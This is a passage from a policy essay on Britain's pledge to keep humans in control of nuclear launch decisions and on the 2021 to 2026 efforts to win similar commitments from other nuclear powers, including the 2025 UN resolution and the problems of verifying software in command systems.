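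The MPs thought Russia no more likely to use nuclear weapons when a machine was in charge, yet they were less willing to defy Russia in that case. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimate when a machine was in charge, or that they would find it easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. The sample was small and the crisis was imaginary. Respondents also learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the automatic system was switched on, whereas in a real crisis a government might suspect a bluff.

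The study does not address whether such a system would work safely, and the researchers warn strongly against building one. It is relevant to the British promise because a ruthless government might see some advantage in doing what Britain has promised not to do. That makes similar promises from other states more valuable and probably harder to get.

### Better analysis and more time

None of this proves that AI would make British nuclear decisions worse. In the invented example, software that cut false alarms from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000,000, and still caught 99% of attacks, would raise the chance that an alarm was real from 1% to about 50%. Software that used different data from the existing system could also provide the independent check that was so useful in the example. Johnson told the Lords committee that AI could perhaps help to clarify matters in the time an American President would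 have to respond, which might be around 30 minutes for a Russian land-based missile and as little as 15 for one fired from a submarine. A prohibition as broad as the one the committee recommended would prevent these benefits as well as the dangers.

It is hard to know whether the software is as good as its makers believe. Engineers can count false alarms in peacetime, but they have no record of large nuclear attacks to train a system on or to measure how many it would catch. Schwartz and Horowitz list this lack of data among the reasons for caution. A crisis may also produce signals unlike any in the peacetime record, so even a well-measured false-alarm rate might not hold during one.

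Britain has a second protection in the submarine on patrol, which lets a Prime Minister wait to see whether an alarm is real. If warheads do arrive, the submarine can still retaliate. Waiting provides an independent check that no software can. A Prime Minister in London might be killed while waiting, and the letters of last resort exist for that case. A government with this option has little need for automated launch. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automated launch systems might appeal more to leaders whose forces might not survive a first strike.

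The submarine is less help if Britain is considering using nuclear weapons first, which its policy of deliberate ambiguity does not rule out. A Prime Minister might then be acting on an assessment of what an adversary was about to do, and by the time waiting showed whether the assessment was right, it would be too late to stop the adversary. The protection also depends on the submarine staying hidden, and ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* raises the possibility that future AI could make submarines easy to detect. If an adversary could reliably find the one British submarine on patrol, a Prime Minister would have far less reason to feel safe waiting.

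As long as a Prime Minister can wait before deciding, Britain gives up little by making the promise. The promise is therefore easy to believe, but it is a weaker example to states with more vulnerable forces, which would be giving up something they might want.

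## Attempts to win a commitment from all five nuclear powers, 2021 to 2026

The idea of asking rival powers to promise human control is older than the British strategy. In its 2021 final report, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that it seek similar commitments from Russia and China. The commissioners conceded that nobody could verify such commitments but thought they could still be stabilising.

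In May 2024 the US was still asking China and Russia to make the commitment. Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, told reporters that the US "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", according to *U.S. Wants China to Pledge It Won't Let AI Control Nuclear Weapons*. Dean thought it would be especially welcome "in a P5 context". The P5 are China, France, Russia, the UK and the US, the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-armed.

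By early December 2026 the five nuclear powers had apparently made no such statement. China had accepted one sentence about the decision to use nuclear weapons, in Lima in November 2024, but Russia does not seem to have accepted even that. The Soviet Union built a semi-automatic retaliation system known as Perimeter. Too little is public about its present condition for outsiders to say whether a Russian promise would require changing it.

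### From a principle to rules

Dean and the commission wanted a statement of principle, but some specialists think an agreement would need to say much more. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), the European Leadership Network's study of the five powers, warned that these states might race to adopt AI before anyone had verified its reliability, because they hoped for an advantage and feared falling behind. It added that the nuclear-weapon states already use older AI techniques in their command systems, and that current deep-learning models, which learn patterns from large amounts of data, pose different and larger problems. A promise to keep all AI out would therefore require these states to remove software they already rely on. A workable agreement would have to specify which kinds of software it covered and for which tasks.

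The risks and benefits are also hard to separate, as the European Leadership Network's *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (2025) observed. This is another reason to write rules for particular uses.

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) called for cooperative agreements to turn the political principle into "operational safeguards". These could take several forms, and a rival could check some much more easily than others.

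| Measure | What each government might do | What the others could check |
|---|---|---|
| Operational rule | Require two people with access to the raw sensor data to confirm a warning before it reaches a leader | The published rule, but hardly whether officers follow it |
| Exchange of information | Tell the others which nuclear tasks it gives to AI and how a person can overrule the software | Whether the account fits budgets, contracts and intelligence |
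| Fail-safe review | Search its own systems for faults that could cause a mistaken or unauthorised launch, and fix them | That a review took place, if the government publishes a summary |
| Ban on a particular use | Promise that no AI will authenticate a launch order | Very little without access to the command system |

A fail-safe review is probably the easiest to obtain, because a government benefits from finding and fixing dangerous faults in its own system whatever its rivals do. A ban is clearer but requires more trust. In an exchange of information, a government that frankly describes where it relies on software also shows an adversary what to attack.

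Rules about warnings and launches could miss the planning that comes before them. In a July 2026 speech, Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, warned that the speed of AI could endanger human oversight of both key decisions and the plans behind them. If planners used AI to write the strike options in peacetime, a leader in a crisis would be choosing among AI-written options even if no AI was running at the time.

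### The UN resolution

In 2025 Mexico took the question to the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote. The United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as co-sponsors of Mexico's draft resolution. Mexico had been consulting other governments since July and assured them that the draft created no new process and had no budgetary cost, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

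In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight over nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not these include AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states that have not yet done so to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" such control, and to rule out systems that autonomously initiate decisions on nuclear use. It also asks them to report voluntarily to relevant forums on how they carry this out, without prejudice to national security. Despite the word "demands", the resolution is not legally binding.

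Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. On 1 December 2025 the full Assembly adopted it by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, Britain, France, Russia and the US voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, Israel and North Korea. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state supported it.

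Russia argued that the Assembly should not take up the subject until the nuclear-weapon states had discussed it among themselves, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. RSIS says only that China's reasons were similar to those of the other nuclear states, so it is unclear whether China shared Russia's objection to the forum or the Western objection to the text.

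### Why Britain voted against

In 2022 Britain encouraged other nuclear states to make a commitment similar to its own. In 2025 it voted against a resolution that urged them to do much the same and whose preamble noted the existing policy of Britain and France.

France explained the vote on 31 October 2025 on behalf of all three Western nuclear powers. It said that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, then repeated their joint commitment to human control, so the vote was not a retreat from that promise (*Explanation of vote after the vote*, 2025). By joining the statement, the Trump administration, in its first year, endorsed wording that the Biden administration had agreed in 2022.

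The complaint about benefits has some basis. The Assembly identified opportunities for AI only in nuclear disarmament, such as better verification, and did not mention software that might reduce false alarms.

Other governments had the same concern but did not vote against the text. According to a transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), Switzerland voted in favour, though it said the text could have better highlighted how AI might help reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. The missing benefits may explain why Britain did not support the text, but they are a weak reason for voting against it.

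Britain probably had other reasons. It publishes almost nothing about how its command system works, and the Assembly was asking for doctrine that put human control into practice. RSIS suggests that the nuclear states wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. British ministers had shown similar caution earlier when they refused to define autonomous weapons. The resolution's sponsors may also have mattered, since all six belong to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which Britain, France and the US reject.

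Britain does not seem to object to the UN discussing military AI in general. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on AI in the military domain by 167 votes to 5. The US and Russia voted against it, but Britain neither opposed it nor abstained. According to Klare, American diplomats had warned that the resolution risked leading to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over AI. The three Western powers explained their nuclear vote jointly, but their motives may have differed.

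Britain's position is consistent if it wants nuclear states to make the promise in their own words and in a forum they control, but harder to defend if it wants as many of them as possible to make it soon. Egypt voted in favour but regretted that Mexico had made the draft much less ambitious to win over the nuclear states, only for them to "turn their back". *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, judged that rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states limited what the resolution could achieve. The Assembly did put the subject on the provisional agenda for its session that began in autumn 2026.

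### A year of missed openings

The next opportunity was the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in spring 2026. It ended without consensus and failed to address the connection between AI and nuclear weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026). At the conference, the French foreign minister said the five nuclear powers would be urged to discuss four subjects under France's chairmanship of the P5 process, the informal talks their officials have held since 2010: measures to reduce strategic risks, a halt to producing material for warheads, the treaty banning nuclear tests, and strategic stability. AI could come under strategic risks, but it was not listed separately.

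Officials from the five nuclear powers met in New York in the week of 5 October. They did not publicise the meeting, which became known because diplomats described it anonymously to Arms Control Today (*Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization*, 2026). By November none of the five governments had said publicly what they discussed or whether they agreed anything. Russia had said this kind of forum should come first, so the silence matters, although it does not show that they ignored AI. The atmosphere was poor. On 8 October the American official Christopher Yeaw publicly repeated an accusation that China had secretly tested a nuclear weapon in 2020. Several diplomatic observers called his presentation "confrontational".

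Six weeks later Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. Their joint statement, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war. The three leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They did not set a time frame for the dialogue or mention AI or human control. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

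Xi had accepted more from Biden two years earlier. The omission does not show that Chinese policy had changed, since, as Croucher (2026) pointed out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, the three leaders also left out Ukraine and Iran and settled for a vow that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had made 41 years before. But the summit was an unusually good chance to extend the Lima sentence to Russia, because China could have repeated it there without breaking with Moscow, which Sullivan had described as the difficulty. Even then, Britain and France would not have been part of the statement.

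The last appeal of the period came from countries that want to abolish nuclear weapons. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the ban treaty called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control and warned about AI in command and early-warning systems, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states, including Britain, had boycotted the conference. The request was close to what Britain had already promised, although many of the 75 countries would regard human control as a stopgap until abolition.

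### Promises nobody can inspect

Sceptics of a five-power pledge have a strong technical case, because compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles because missiles are large and slow to build, but software is harder to check. If Britain invited Russian inspectors to examine the program that sorts its warning data, they could read the code and watch the program pass a warning to an officer, yet they could not be sure that the same program was running in the operational bunker. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short string computed from a program's code that changes if the code does, could show that two copies matched. It could not rule out a different program somewhere else, and an engineer could install an update the day after the inspectors left. A thorough inspection might also teach Russia how to deceive the British system.

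Even a perfect inspection of the code would miss much of what determines whether people actually control the decision. An officer who can reject a warning may still approve every one because of automation bias. Inspectors would also need to know how the officer was trained, how much time the officer had to decide and what happened to colleagues who overrode the system.

Governments are struggling to agree on physical inspections as well. New START, the last treaty capping the American and Russian arsenals, expired in early 2026. In October CNN reported that China had proposed reciprocal visits to nuclear weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied this to Arms Control Today. The US mission to the UN dismissed the norm against nuclear testing as "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty", although the test-ban treaty has a verification system that can detect the ground shaking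 from a nuclear test. An administration that dismisses that norm has no obvious reason to trust a Russian or Chinese promise about software, which would be harder to verify.

Secrecy could also make the pledge constrain the more open governments most. A journalist, a legislator or a disgruntled contractor would be much more likely to expose a broken promise in Britain or the US than in Russia or China.

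Supporters can reply that a government has less to gain from hiding the worst violation, a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself, because such a machine deters an adversary only if the adversary knows about it. A government that built one secretly would give up that deterrence, though it might still want the machine to guarantee retaliation if its leaders were killed. The sceptics have a stronger case about software that informs decisions, because a government could hand more and more of its warning analysis to AI and lose nothing by keeping it secret.

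Supporters also expect a shared statement to set a norm, open talks and make it politically harder for states to reverse their position. There is some evidence that such a statement can set a norm. The General Assembly took up the Lima sentence, which two presidents had agreed, and urged other states to make "similar explicit declarations". If the nuclear powers had thought such texts meaningless, they would have had little reason to oppose one.

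There is less evidence that statements open talks. More than four years after Britain's appeal, the known results are the sentence from Lima and an October meeting whose agenda is secret. The evidence that statements prevent reversals is mixed. The Trump administration repeated the three-power commitment in October 2025, but in June 2026 it rescinded Biden's instruction to American agencies, with few visible political consequences. A joint statement with allies may be harder to abandon than a domestic order, but no government has yet openly tried to abandon this one.

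Outside pressure might still work slowly. Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued that the ban-treaty conference had influenced even the governments that stayed away. Her examples included an inquiry into Britain's nuclear-test veterans, which the UK had opened the week before. The timing at most suggests a link, and opening an inquiry into past tests is a much smaller step for a government than changing how it commands its weapons.

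A five-power pledge would therefore be useful mainly as a public rejection of automatic launch and a starting point for more detailed talks. It would give Britain little assurance about the software Russia and China use to warn of an attack.

### Burnham and the G20

Britain has since begun a broader campaign. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. His office said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

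Nuclear weapons are not among the subjects announced for the G20, though "human oversight" is broad enough to include them. All five recognised nuclear powers belong to the group, as does India, which makes it an attractive place to seek a commitment. But it deals mainly with economic questions, and adding nuclear command could make a difficult negotiation harder. Britain would also have to explain to Mexico, Brazil and Indonesia, fellow G20 members, why it voted against the 2025 resolution they sponsored.
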